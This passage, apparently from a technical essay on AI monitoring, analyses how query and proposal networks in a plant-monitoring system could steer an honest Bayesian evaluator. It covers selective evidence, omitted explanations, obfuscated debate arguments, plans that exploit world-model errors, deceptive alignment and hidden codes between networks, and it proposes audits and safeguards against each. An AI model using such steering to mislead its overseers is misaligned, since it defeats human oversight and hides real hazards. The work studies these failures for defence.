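An explicit model can use only the observations it receives, and in the plant monitor the query network chooses many of them. The network can therefore influence the stated belief even if the model applies Bayes' rule perfectly. The network's choices can also reveal something about the plant before any answer comes back.

### Expected information gain

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the standard measure of a question's value in 1956. For a question $a$ with answer $y$ and an unknown $\theta$, such as the cause of an alarm, the expected information gain is

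$$\mathrm{EIG}(a)=H[P(\theta)]-\mathbb E_{y}\,H[P(\theta\mid a,y)]=H[P(y\mid a)]-\mathbb E_{\theta}\,H[P(y\mid\theta,a)]$$

where $H$ is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first form is the average fall in uncertainty about the cause. The second gives the same number and is often easier to compute. It takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the cause were known. After the 14:02 frame, the result of a visit to the valve is uncertain by 0.882 bits, and 0.426 of those bits come from the inspector's own mistakes. The difference is the gain of about 0.46 bits that sent the inspector there.

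The subtraction stops a system from asking questions just because their answers are unpredictable. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of guessing a famous person. Nobody can predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but knowing who the person is would hardly help predict the answer, so the question scores 0.01. "Is this person European?" scores 0.80. A language model writes several candidate questions, and the system uses the formula to pick one. Across tests based on the game 20 Questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points compared with letting the language model choose the question itself.

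In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model likewise suggests experiments for a program to score, because no program can score infinitely many. An experiment that the language model never suggests therefore gets no score, much like a hypothesis that a proposal network never draws. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), the language model writes out a belief that supplies the probabilities in the formula. One version of that system needed roughly 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level of confidence in the right conclusion.

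### Networks that learn to ask

Using the formula directly is slow because the system has to compute a new posterior after every answer and then search over the possible questions. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) moves this work to training time, as amortized inference does for posteriors, by training a network that takes the past questions and answers and returns the next question.

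To train it, they draw an imaginary truth $\theta_0$ from the model's prior, let the network ask its questions, and simulate the answers. They then score the finished record $h_T$ by how well it picks out the truth from $L$ decoys drawn from the same prior:

$$\log\frac{P(h_T\mid\theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}P(h_T\mid\theta_\ell)}$$

The average of this score is a lower bound on the total information the questions yield. No step computes a posterior, either during training or in use.

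One test was to locate two hidden signal sources with 30 measurements. The measurements chosen by the network yielded 10.9 to 12.4 nats of information (units based on natural logarithms), compared with 8.8 to 8.9 for the best fixed set. A conventional method that updated its posterior after each measurement yielded 8.8 to 9.1, and took about two and a half hours to choose its measurements, compared with a twentieth of a second for the network.

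Foster and colleagues suggest two reasons why the network beat the slower, conventional method. That method relies on an approximate posterior, which may be poor, and it looks only one question ahead. They compare the second problem to cutting a line into three equal parts. The best single cut is in the middle, but anyone who starts there can no longer get equal thirds.

This network is unlikely to contain a hidden belief, because it was trained on the explicit model's simulations and its only input is what that model has recorded. If it keeps returning to one corner, an observer can infer that earlier readings there were strong, but those readings are already in the record.

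Language models bring in outside knowledge. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) used expected information gain as a training reward. This more than doubled a small model's success at 20 Questions, at less than a twenty-fifth of BED-LLM's running cost. But the model being trained also supplied the candidate answers and likelihoods used to calculate the reward, so any mistaken beliefs it had could distort its training.

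A network can also produce good questions without being able to report what it has learned. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) trained a language model to imitate a Bayesian program that recommends films. The program has a simulated user compare ten pairs of films, then recommends one of forty others. A model that copied only the program's questions and recommendations found the user's favourite 8.5% of the time. A model that also learned to write down the program's beliefs found it 34.5% of the time, and the program itself found it 41% of the time.

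Li and colleagues then applied an optimal Bayesian calculation to the first model's transcripts and recovered much of the program's success. The questions had gathered the information, but the model couldn't turn it into a recommendation. Although each result comes from a single training run, this suggests that an auditor who sees a clever series of questions shouldn't assume that the network contains a matching belief for a probe to find. Some of the information may lie in the order of operations, as in Cummins's fault-finding program.

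### When the question is itself evidence

The situation changes if the query network reads something that the explicit model has not recorded. Let $h$ be the record so far. The full update after asking $a$ and hearing $y$ is

$$P(\theta\mid h,a,y)\;\propto\;P(\theta\mid h)\;P(a\mid\theta,h)\;P(y\mid\theta,a,h)$$

The middle factor is the probability that the system would ask this question if $\theta$ were true. Most models leave it out, which is harmless if it is the same for every $\theta$, because it then cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one.

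Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave general conditions for leaving it out. He was writing about data with gaps, and the answer to an unasked question is such a gap. A Bayesian may ignore the process that caused the gaps if two conditions hold:

- The data are "missing at random", which means that, given everything on record, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing values.
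- The parameters of that process are "distinct" from the ones being estimated, so that learning about one says nothing about the other.

Statisticians call a selection process that meets both conditions ignorable. Lu and Copas proved in *Missing at random* that the first condition is also necessary for ignorability when inference is likelihood-based and the model belongs to a class known as complete. Foster and colleagues' network meets the first condition by design, because each choice depends only on the record. Their formula for the probability of a record therefore has no term for the network.

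Another valve in the plant shows what happens when the condition fails. The model's prior for a leak there is 30%. An inspection finds 80% of leaks and never gives a false alarm. The inspector finds nothing, and the model calculates

$$\frac{0.3\times0.2}{0.3\times0.2+0.7}\approx 8\%$$

But suppose the query network sends an inspector only when it detects a faint stain on the pipe, the model has no variable for the stain, and a leak is 70% likely when the stain is present. Starting from 70%, the same calculation with the same inspector's report gives about 32%, so the model's stated belief is too low by a factor of four. The decision to send an inspector was evidence that multiplied the odds of a leak by 5.4, and the model did not account for it.

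Alarms without an inspection are evidence too. The probability of a leak across all alarms is 30%, so if the stain appears in a quarter of them, the probability in the other three quarters must be about 17%.

| What has happened | Stated belief in a leak | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| The network sends nobody | 30% | 17% |
| An inspector is on the way | 30% | 70% |
| The inspector finds nothing | 8% | 32% |
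| The inspector finds a leak | 100% | 100% |

Unlike the open cabinet door, which left the stated belief calibrated, this error would show up in the track record, since about a third of the alarms rated at 8% would turn out to be leaks. But someone would have to find those leaks, and the plant has little reason to send someone back to a valve that its monitor rates as almost certainly sound.

A doctor's choice of test can itself carry information about a patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) examined 272 common laboratory tests in the records of 669,452 patients in Boston. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with the patient's odds of survival. The paper also compared the timing of orders with the results for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them. The doctors had presumably seen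 or suspected something that the database did not contain.

The amount of testing is also informative. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones. A researcher who keeps only the patients with plenty of data therefore ends up with an unusually sick sample. Estimating the missing results doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, one network estimates them, but the paper notes that a second network, which makes the diagnosis, can still partly detect which tests doctors ordered.

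### The bias in active learning

Selection can bias estimates even when it depends only on recorded facts. In active learning, a system chooses which examples people should label and then learns from those labels. It tends to choose difficult or unusual examples, so its average error on them overstates its error in general.

Suppose a model is wrong about all ten of a plant's old valves and right about the other ninety. Its true error rate is 10%. An auditor checks ten valves, using a selection rule that gives each check a 50% chance of going to an old valve. On average, half the checks find an error, so the apparent error rate is 50%.

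Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving the $m$-th of $M$ checks the weight

$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of valves and $q_m$ is the probability the rule assigned to the valve it picked. On the first check, each old valve has a 5% chance of being picked and each of the others about 0.56%. An old valve gets a weight of 0.27 and any other a weight of 1.73. Over many repetitions, the weighted average comes to the correct 10%. If the rule picks valves with equal probability, every weight is 1.

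In 1992 the physicist David MacKay dismissed this bias, arguing that from a Bayesian point of view only the likelihood of the observed labels should matter. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MacKay was assuming the model is correct. If the true relationship is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, the best line depends on where the data lie. The researchers tested this on a pool of 101 points, five of them in a remote cluster. Without the weights, the unusual points pulled the line away from the best fit for the whole pool, but with the weights, a few labels gave almost the same line as the full set.

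However, the correction made neural networks slightly worse at recognising handwritten digits. Active learning makes the training error too high, which had partly offset the networks' tendency to overfit and make it too low. Farquhar and colleagues advise deciding case by case whether to use the correction in training, but say that it takes little extra work and usually helps when evaluating a finished model. Few researchers seem to have considered the problem. Of 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images, two mentioned the bias and none corrected it.

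An explicit model with a few handwritten variables probably resembles the straight line more than the neural network, so designers who fit its parameters to chosen inspections should take the bias seriously. An auditor who uses such inspections to compute the monitor's track record should nearly always apply the weights.

### Questions that never get asked

Weighting cannot correct for examples that the rule never picks. If the rule above skipped the old valves entirely, the model would be right on every check and the weighted error rate would be 0%. Farquhar and colleagues show that the estimate is too low by exactly the amount the skipped examples contribute to the total error.

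Expected information gain can produce this kind of neglect because it is calculated from the model's stated probability, even when that probability is wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of tampering, but the model wrongly puts it at 0.1%. A perfect check of the sensor cabinet would have an expected gain of 0.72 bits under the right probability, but has only 0.011 bits under the wrong one. The system therefore puts almost any other inspection ahead of the one that would correct its belief.

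Language models' overconfidence makes this worse. They tend to favour a few hypotheses, so Choudhury and colleagues' system gives equal probability to every distinct suggestion that fits the earlier answers.

In a game of guessing a secret word, Li and colleagues' model kept a written list of the words that were still possible. In about 2% of games, it mistakenly removed the right word from the list, then repeated a single guess until it ran out of attempts. The program it imitated never made such mistakes, so its training included no examples of recovering from one. Another model, trained to imitate random questions, needed more guesses in typical games but never got stuck in the test.

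The model may also be wrong in its structure, which a measure of uncertainty about its parameters will not detect. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) compares several families of models at once and splits the information gain into two parts:

$$I(Y;M,\Theta)=I(Y;M)+I(Y;\Theta\mid M)$$

Here $Y$ is the result of an experiment, $M$ the model family and $\Theta$ its parameters. The first part favours experiments for which the families predict different results. This makes a wrong model easier to detect, provided the pool already contains a better one.

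### Keeping the choice of questions honest

The simplest way to keep evidence missing from the explicit model from influencing the queries is to give the query network only the stated belief and the model's own record as input. In the plant, engineers would cut the connection from the encoder's inner layer to the query network. Rubin's missing-at-random condition then holds by construction, but the network can no longer use the stain. A better option, where possible, is to add a variable for the stain to the explicit model. The network can then use the stain without violating the condition, which restricts dependence only on what the model has not recorded.

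Restricting the inputs still leaves two gaps. First, Rubin's second condition may fail. If the query network was trained on maintenance records that the explicit model never received, it may have learned to query valves from one supplier more often because those valves leak more. Each choice depends only on recorded facts, but the pattern of choices is evidence about leak rates. Second, answers can go missing after a query. An inspector who smells gas may leave at once without filing a report, so the model should not treat a missing report as uninformative.

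Randomising some of the queries helps with both hidden evidence and neglected questions. Farquhar and colleagues suggest mixing in a few random queries, as with a proposal network, or turning the scores of all the options into probabilities and sampling from them. If the log marks which inspections were random, the 8% stated after a random inspection is correct.

An auditor can also use random inspections to test for hidden beliefs without access to the network's activations. At the valve with the stain, random inspections find a leak 24% of the time, while inspections chosen by the network find one 56% of the time. The model's prior of 30% predicts 24% for both. Fifty inspections of each kind would usually be enough to reveal the difference and show that the network has information that the model lacks.

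Random visits, like random proposals, will rarely reach any particular one of four hundred parts, so the most dangerous possibilities need to be checked on a fixed schedule, regardless of any stated belief.

Designers can also restore the missing factor by modelling the selection rule. In the example, the network sends an inspector for 58% of leaks and 11% of other alarms. A model with these two numbers raises the probability of a leak to 70% when the inspector sets out and lowers it to 32% if she finds nothing. If no inspector is sent, the model lowers the probability to 17%. Agniel and colleagues similarly argue that the processes behind hospital data can yield insight if researchers model them explicitly.

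Estimating the two numbers requires knowing how often there was a leak when the network sent nobody, so this remedy also depends on some random inspections. The numbers go out of date whenever engineers retrain the network. Once the model treats a query as evidence, the query network can also change the stated belief just by issuing one, which would be dangerous if training had led it to favor one belief over another.

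## How proposals and queries could steer an honest evaluator

Even if the plant's explicit model is accurate and applies Bayes' rule correctly to everything it receives, a proposal or query network with its own aim can influence the model's conclusions. A network has an aim, in this sense, if its choices tend to bring about some result, such as keeping inspectors out of the sensor cabinet, whether or not anything inside the network represents that result. How much the network can influence the conclusions depends on whether it chooses the evidence, the explanations, the arguments or the plans.

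### Choosing the evidence

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs the investigation, including the choice of witnesses and forensic tests, but he must by law report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation was designed.

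The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation and convicts 30% if the investigation is perfect. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 1,000 defendants, it incriminates 300 guilty people and 300 innocent ones. A defendant it incriminates is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, and the judge convicts. She convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that 70% are innocent and updates correctly every time.

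The investigation is useless to her because she wrongly convicts 300 people per 1,000, and she would also have made 300 mistakes if she had acquitted everyone.

Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs average out to the prior. Here they do, since 60% of the time she believes 50% and otherwise she believes 0%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some investigation can produce any set of beliefs with the right average. This also limits the prosecutor. Starting from a prior $p$, the chance of raising a correct belief to a threshold $t$ is at most

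$$P(\text{posterior}\ge t)\le\frac{p}{t}$$

The limit holds even if he asks many questions and stops as soon as the belief crosses the threshold.

Suppose the plant calls in a security team whenever the stated probability of tampering reaches 20%, and the prior is 5%. A query network that tends to bring the team in can do so for at most 25% of alarms, compared with 5% if every inspection were perfect. To reach 25%, it would need an inspection that never misses tampering but wrongly indicates it in 21% of innocent cases. A network that tends to keep the team away can do so more easily, by choosing queries that reveal nothing about tampering.

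Giving the query network only the stated belief and the model's record removes hidden evidence, but it doesn't prevent this kind of persuasion, because the prosecutor knows nothing about the defendant that the judge doesn't. The stated belief even gives the network what the prosecutor needs most, the judge's prior. If he mistakenly thought the prior was 35% and designed his investigation accordingly, an incriminating result would raise her belief to only 44%, and she would never convict. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who doesn't know the prior, but a query network that reads the stated belief always knows it.

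Calibration checks will not detect the steering, since half of the convicted defendants are guilty. But Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the best investigation for the prosecutor leaves the judge indifferent when she convicts and certain when she acquits. An auditor can therefore look for stated beliefs that cluster just past the thresholds for action, and can also compare each query with the alternatives. In the plant, the inspection with many false alarms has an expected information gain of 0.11 bits, while a perfect one has 0.29. If both cost the same, there should be a good reason for the network's choice of the less informative one.

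Designers can also remove the incentive by making the response proportional to the belief. If the plant assigned guards in proportion to the probability of tampering, the average number of guards would depend only on the prior, no matter how the network chose its questions.

### Choosing the explanation

A proposal network can change what the existing evidence seems to mean without adding any evidence. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) studies a persuader who offers explanations of data everyone has already seen. The listener adopts whichever explanation makes the data most probable, given her prior beliefs about the world.

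In the paper's main example, an investor considers a founder whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. By default, she assumes that all the founder's startups have the same unknown success rate, and before seeing the record she considers every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The persuader wants her to invest, so he claims that the founder changed after the second failure. The table gives the paper's two explanations and three others the persuader could have offered, evaluated with the same calculation.

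| Explanation | Probability of this record | Forecast for the next startup |
|---|---|---|
| The success rate never changed | 1.7% | 57% |
| It changed after the first startup | 2.5% | 67% |
| It changed after the second | 8.3% | 80% |
| It changed after the third | 2.8% | 75% |
| It changed after the fourth | 1.7% | 67% |

The persuader's explanation fits five times as well as the default, so the investor adopts it and forecasts 80%, even if the default is true.

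There is a limit here too, because an explanation that makes the data unsurprising cannot also make them strong evidence. For an explanation $m$ of the evidence $x$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta\mid x,m)=\frac{P(x\mid\theta,m)\,P(\theta)}{P(x\mid m)}\le\frac{P(\theta)}{P(x\mid m)}$$

If tampering has a prior probability of 5% and the true explanation gives the evidence a probability of 25%, an explanation that fits at least as well can raise the probability of tampering to 20% at most. If the true explanation gives the evidence a probability below 5%, the limit disappears. Detailed evidence nearly always has a low probability under every explanation, so in practice this limit gives an AI system little protection. Schwartzstein and Sunderam likewise find that more data can help a persuader, because a longer record gives him more places to claim that something changed.

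An evaluator that follows Bayes' rule would weigh both how well each explanation fits the evidence and how plausible it was beforehand. If the investor gives a constant success rate a prior of 90% and divides the other 10% equally among the four possible changes, her forecast is 61%. Averaging alone is not enough, because she forecasts 76% if she gives equal weight to the default and the persuader's explanation. Designers therefore need to set the priors for explanations before the proposal network sees the evidence.

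New evidence also helps. Schwartzstein and Sunderam examine *Good to Great*, a business book which claims that 11 companies each became exceptional at a particular point. When the book came out, a model with such a change fitted the companies' stock returns eight times as well as one without. With nearly twenty more years of returns, it fitted 25% worse.

Even with good priors, the evaluator weighs only the explanations it receives. In the earlier example with three causes, tampering should get a probability of 20%. If the proposal network leaves out the pump, tampering gets 40%, and if it also leaves out the valve, tampering gets 100%. The limit of $p/t$ doesn't apply, because the evaluator is no longer averaging over all the possible explanations. A proposal network with an aim can therefore steer the evaluator further by leaving explanations out than by inventing clever ones.

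A persuader can also supply several ways of interpreting a signal before anyone has observed it, a case Aina analyses. A proposal network could, for example, offer "the intruder disabled the gauge" if the second gauge is silent, and "the intruder forgot the gauge" if it disagrees with the first. The stated probability of tampering then rises whatever happens, which correct updating never allows. An auditor can test for this by running the monitor on each possible reading and checking that the average of the resulting beliefs, weighted by the probability of each reading, equals the monitor's initial belief.

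The effect of adding a second network with the opposite aim depends on whether the networks choose the evidence or explain it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam cite a later result by Kamenica and Gentzkow that competing lawyers who choose the evidence reveal everything. But when competing lawyers explain fixed evidence to a jury that is open to any interpretation, the jury reaches the verdict it would have reached without the evidence.

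### Choosing the argument

Some claims are too complicated to evaluate in one step, so the proposer has to supply an argument. In AI debate, two AI systems argue about a question, and a person judges the result. In the recursive version, one debater splits its claim into simpler subclaims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until a person can check what remains. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the debaters don't write out the whole argument because the version a person can follow may be far too long for the AI to produce.

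In 2020 Beth Barnes described a serious weakness of debate that had emerged in experiments with people. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into subclaims so that everyone knows one of them is false but nobody can find which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates these obfuscated arguments with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a large number is not prime, but finding its factors may be practically impossible. The dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that each range contains none. The opponent knows that this is wrong but cannot tell which range to dispute. If the debater splits the ranges into ten parts three times, there are 1,000 final claims. If only one is false, checking a claim at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it.

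An evaluator that has checked 999 steps and found them all correct may be tempted to accept the conclusion. A coherent one would keep its certainty that the number isn't prime and conclude that one of the other steps is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues build a debate around this kind of answer, with a prover that makes the argument and an estimator that only assigns probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes.
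2. The prover predicts whether this probability is too high or too low, and splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the original question. The prover gains if the new figure differs from the old one in the direction it predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the process repeats. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

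With ten ranges, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose the prover picks one and predicts that 90% is too low. If a person could then check that range, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 once, for an average of zero. It could do better only with information about where the factor is. The estimator therefore only needs to spread its probability suitably over the places the flaw could be, without finding it.

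The prover also receives a reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's first probability. Over many questions, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that some estimator can hold any prover's average payoff to

$$\mathbb E[\text{payoff}]\le\frac{P(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}}+\eta$$

where $d$ is the depth of the debate and $\eta$ is a margin that shrinks as the estimator uses more computing power. A prover that answers correctly can secure at least $1/\rho^{\,d+1}$ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does, if two conditions hold. It must be able to answer every subclaim it raises, and its argument must be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim has at most a probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing.

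If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has $\rho=4$. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has $\rho=10$. The training signal weakens as $\rho^d$ grows, where $d$ is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, a useful signal takes on the order of 64 debates for the first argument and 1,000 for the second. Correct arguments lose if they are too fragile, which makes the method less useful but not less safe, because the limit on a dishonest prover's payoff does not require stability.

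The result is theoretical, and the guaranteed estimator may be impractical. Its size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round, which is about a billion when $q = 10$. The proof constructs the estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so training would have to find it some other way. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which the current version fixes with a new definition of stability.

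The more important limitation for the plant is that the guarantee covers only the average over many questions. If someone has tampered with a sensor in one alarm out of a thousand, a prover that misleads only in those cases loses about a thousandth of its payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also leave open how to stop debaters from hiding information in their choice of subclaims.

### Choosing the plan

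The proposer may also suggest actions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that an AI system should act only after a verifier has used a world model to check the system's output against a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects of an action. The verifier must produce a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm. The AI that proposes the action can remain a black box. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that an interpretable world model may be much easier to build than an interpretable planner, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays it well.

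The proof applies to the model, and the model may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1\%$, this is 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000. But $\varepsilon$ must hold for the plan the system actually proposes, whereas an engineer would usually estimate it from ordinary operation.

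Suppose the plant's model assumes that a relief valve always opens at 12 bar, but the planning network has learned from old records that the valve sticks in freezing weather. A plan to raise the pressure on a freezing night would then pass verification. Such nights may be rare enough that the model's average error is tiny, but the chance of an error under this plan could be close to 100%. An optimiser can find such errors by chance, as the earlier experiments with learned models showed, but a network with a hidden belief about the valve can target them directly. If the specification is right, any harmful plan that passes must rely on an error in the model, so a proposer with a harmful aim has a strong incentive to learn where the errors are.

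Dalrymple and colleagues propose several safeguards. The model can represent its own uncertainty, and for people and other complicated systems it can specify a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. While the plan runs, monitors can look for signs that the model is wrong and switch to a trusted backup. The system can also limit its approval to a short period, after which it must verify the plan again.

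Checking a plan against a whole set of possible behaviours is the strongest of these safeguards against a proposer that knows more than the model. If the set includes a valve that sticks, the proposer gains no advantage from knowing that the real valve sticks. Such a set is called an "over-approximation" because it includes everything the real system could do and usually more. The main dispute is whether an over-approximation can be complete and still narrow enough for any useful plan to pass.

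*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the sources of the two most substantial critiques. In the discussion below it, one critic called it "risible" to claim that useful over-approximations are feasible. The critic praised the plan for runtime monitoring but said monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Another comment raised the question of how anyone could construct a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that the approach does not depend on a zero failure rate, since the specification itself can involve probabilities of harm.

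That reply is fair, but a bound above zero still has to account for the proposer's choice of plan. Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate enough world models must be possible. This seems right, but the accurate model may be inside the planning network, while the verifier uses a worse one.

The critics' objections are strongest for plans that depend on how people will react. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower uses, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In these uses, the specification covers a limited set of outputs, and the proposer has much less room to exploit what the model leaves out.

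### Where an aim could come from

None of this matters much unless the networks tend to steer the evaluator. Training on outcomes is the most straightforward source of such a tendency. If designers reward the query network for closing incidents quickly, and investigations of tampering take days, the network will learn to avoid questions that lead to those investigations. This can happen without anyone intending it, and without the network having any concept of tampering.

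Training on accuracy removes this particular incentive. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. They say a classifier trained on the log-probability of the correct answer has no such preference, but a classifier does have one if its training counts one category double. If the true probability of tampering is 5%, giving tampering cases double weight raises the output that scores best in training to 9.5%. Their own training method also tries to exclude all feedback about the consequences of a prediction.

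However, outcomes can affect training through the data that define accuracy. If staff read the monitor's message before they record the cause of an alarm, they may record a persuasive mistake as the truth. A proposal network trained on those records then gets credit for persuading people. The same problem arises if designers reward a proposer whenever the evaluator assigns its explanations high probability, because the easiest way to earn the reward may be to find explanations that the evaluator overrates. The adversary that beat KataGo found the program's blind spot in a similar way.

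A network may also learn an aim that differs from the one its designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in 2019 for networks that learn to search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. In training, "help the staff find the cause" and "get the staff to agree" might earn the same reward, and only a new situation would reveal which the network had learned. Dalrymple and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems failed to take on their intended goals in roughly this way. They also discuss deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, and cite theoretical work for it. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised network is very unlikely to start with a lasting goal, since pursuing one requires many coordinated choices. That is plausible, but it is weak evidence about what the network will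 learn later.

A proposer could also steer an evaluator through shared weights. If a plant monitor's proposer and a learned evaluator were two outputs of one network, as in AlphaZero, rewarding the proposer for quick closures would also change the layers that the evaluator depends on. This could bias the evaluator even if it never received a misleading argument. Separate weights prevent this, although two networks trained on the same data may still make the same mistakes.

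Researchers have observed networks exploiting flaws in an evaluator or a model, networks learning unintended goals, and two networks developing a hidden code because their joint objective rewarded it. People have also produced obfuscated arguments in debates. The claim that a proposal or query network would develop a lasting aim to mislead an accurate explicit model is still an inference from these observations, which come from other settings. Steering through a badly chosen reward requires much weaker assumptions, and designers should expect it.

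### Soundness without disclosure

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the component that generates hypotheses doesn't have to be neutral if the component that estimates their probabilities is. They compare the two to a prover and a verifier in the theory of proof systems, where a limited but trustworthy verifier can use advice from a powerful but untrusted prover.

A proof system has two basic guarantees. Soundness means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim, except perhaps with a small probability. Completeness means that for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept it. For example, a prover might claim that a large number has factors and supply two of them. The verifier checks the claim by multiplying them, so the prover's motives don't affect the result.

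This works well against false claims that the verifier can check, which is why an explicit evaluator is valuable even when its proposal network is unreliable. But soundness only concerns the claims that a prover submits, so a prover that knows the factors and stays silent doesn't violate it. Completeness doesn't help either, because it guarantees that an honest prover could convince the verifier, not that the actual prover will try.

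In the plant, a proposal network whose activations track the open cabinet door can submit "the pump bearing is worn" and "the valve seal is old". Even if both are true and the evaluator assesses them perfectly, the operator won't learn about the door. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the law required the prosecutor to report every result. An automatic log can similarly ensure that inspection results are reported, but it can't reveal what a network has learned unless someone knows where to look for it.

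Designers can require the prover to answer a specific question, as in prover-estimator debate. If the operator asks whether someone tampered with the sensor, a prover trained this way has an incentive to answer correctly, provided it can break the answer into stable subclaims. It has no such incentive to mention tampering when the operator doesn't ask.

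## When the stated belief limits what the whole system can use

Designers may not be able to make everything a network has learned explicit, but they can restrict how that knowledge affects the system's actions. If the plant monitor chooses every action from the stated belief alone, its actions can't carry more information about the plant's current state than that belief does. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, and it depends on several conditions that real systems often don't meet.

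### Deriving the limit

The derivation needs four symbols:

- $W$ is the present state of the world, such as whether someone has tampered with the sensor.
- $X$ is the raw input, such as camera frames and gauge readings.
- $B$ is the stated belief, meaning all the numbers that the explicit model passes on.
- $A$ is the action, such as where the monitor sends an inspector.

The mutual information $I(A;W)$ is how much an observer could learn about the world from the action alone. The conditional version $I(A;X\mid B)$ is how much the raw input still reveals about the action to someone who already knows the stated belief. If the system observes the present state of the plant only through $X$, then

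$$I(A;W)\;\le\;I(A,B;W)\;=\;I(B;W)+I(A;W\mid B)\;\le\;I(B;W)+I(A;X\mid B)$$

The first step holds because seeing $B$ as well as $A$ can't reduce what the observer learns. The middle step splits the total into what the belief reveals and what the action adds. The last step is the data processing inequality. Any extra information in the action came from the raw input, so the action can't reveal more about the world than about that input.

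If the action depends on the raw input only through the stated belief, then $I(A;X\mid B)=0$, and

$$I(A;W)\le I(B;W)$$

The longer formula is useful when this condition fails. A side path carries information to the output without passing through the stated belief, and $I(A;X\mid B)$ limits how much all the side paths together can add.

In the auditor's archive of past alarms, half involved tampering, and the stated belief removed 0.15 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether an alarm did. If the belief contains no more information about tampering than that, a monitor that relies only on it can decide correctly whether to investigate tampering in at most about 72% of these alarms. Suppose the auditor finds that the monitor decides correctly in 90%. Its decisions then carry at least 0.53 bits about tampering, so the auditor can conclude, without inspecting any network, that at least 0.38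 bits came from somewhere other than the stated belief.

However, the 0.15 bits was an estimate of usable information, while the limit applies to Shannon information, which can be higher. Before concluding that there is a side path, the auditor should check whether a more flexible probe can extract more information from the stated belief.

### When an exact belief loses nothing

Acting only through a belief need not make a system worse. The classical setting is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts in a world whose state it can't see directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques from operations research to this problem. The agent's belief $b(s)$ is the probability of each state $s$ given everything it has observed and done. After an action $a$ and a new observation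 $o$, the belief becomes

$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s',a)\sum_s P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum predicts where the world has moved, and the first factor corrects that prediction using the observation.

This belief is a sufficient statistic for the history, meaning that the history adds no information about the state once the belief is known. Two histories that lead to the same belief give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next under any plan, so an agent has no reason to treat them differently. Lidayan, Bjorner and colleagues (2025), in *ABBEL*, credit Åström with showing in 1965 that the belief is also minimal, so nothing smaller would suffice for optimal control.

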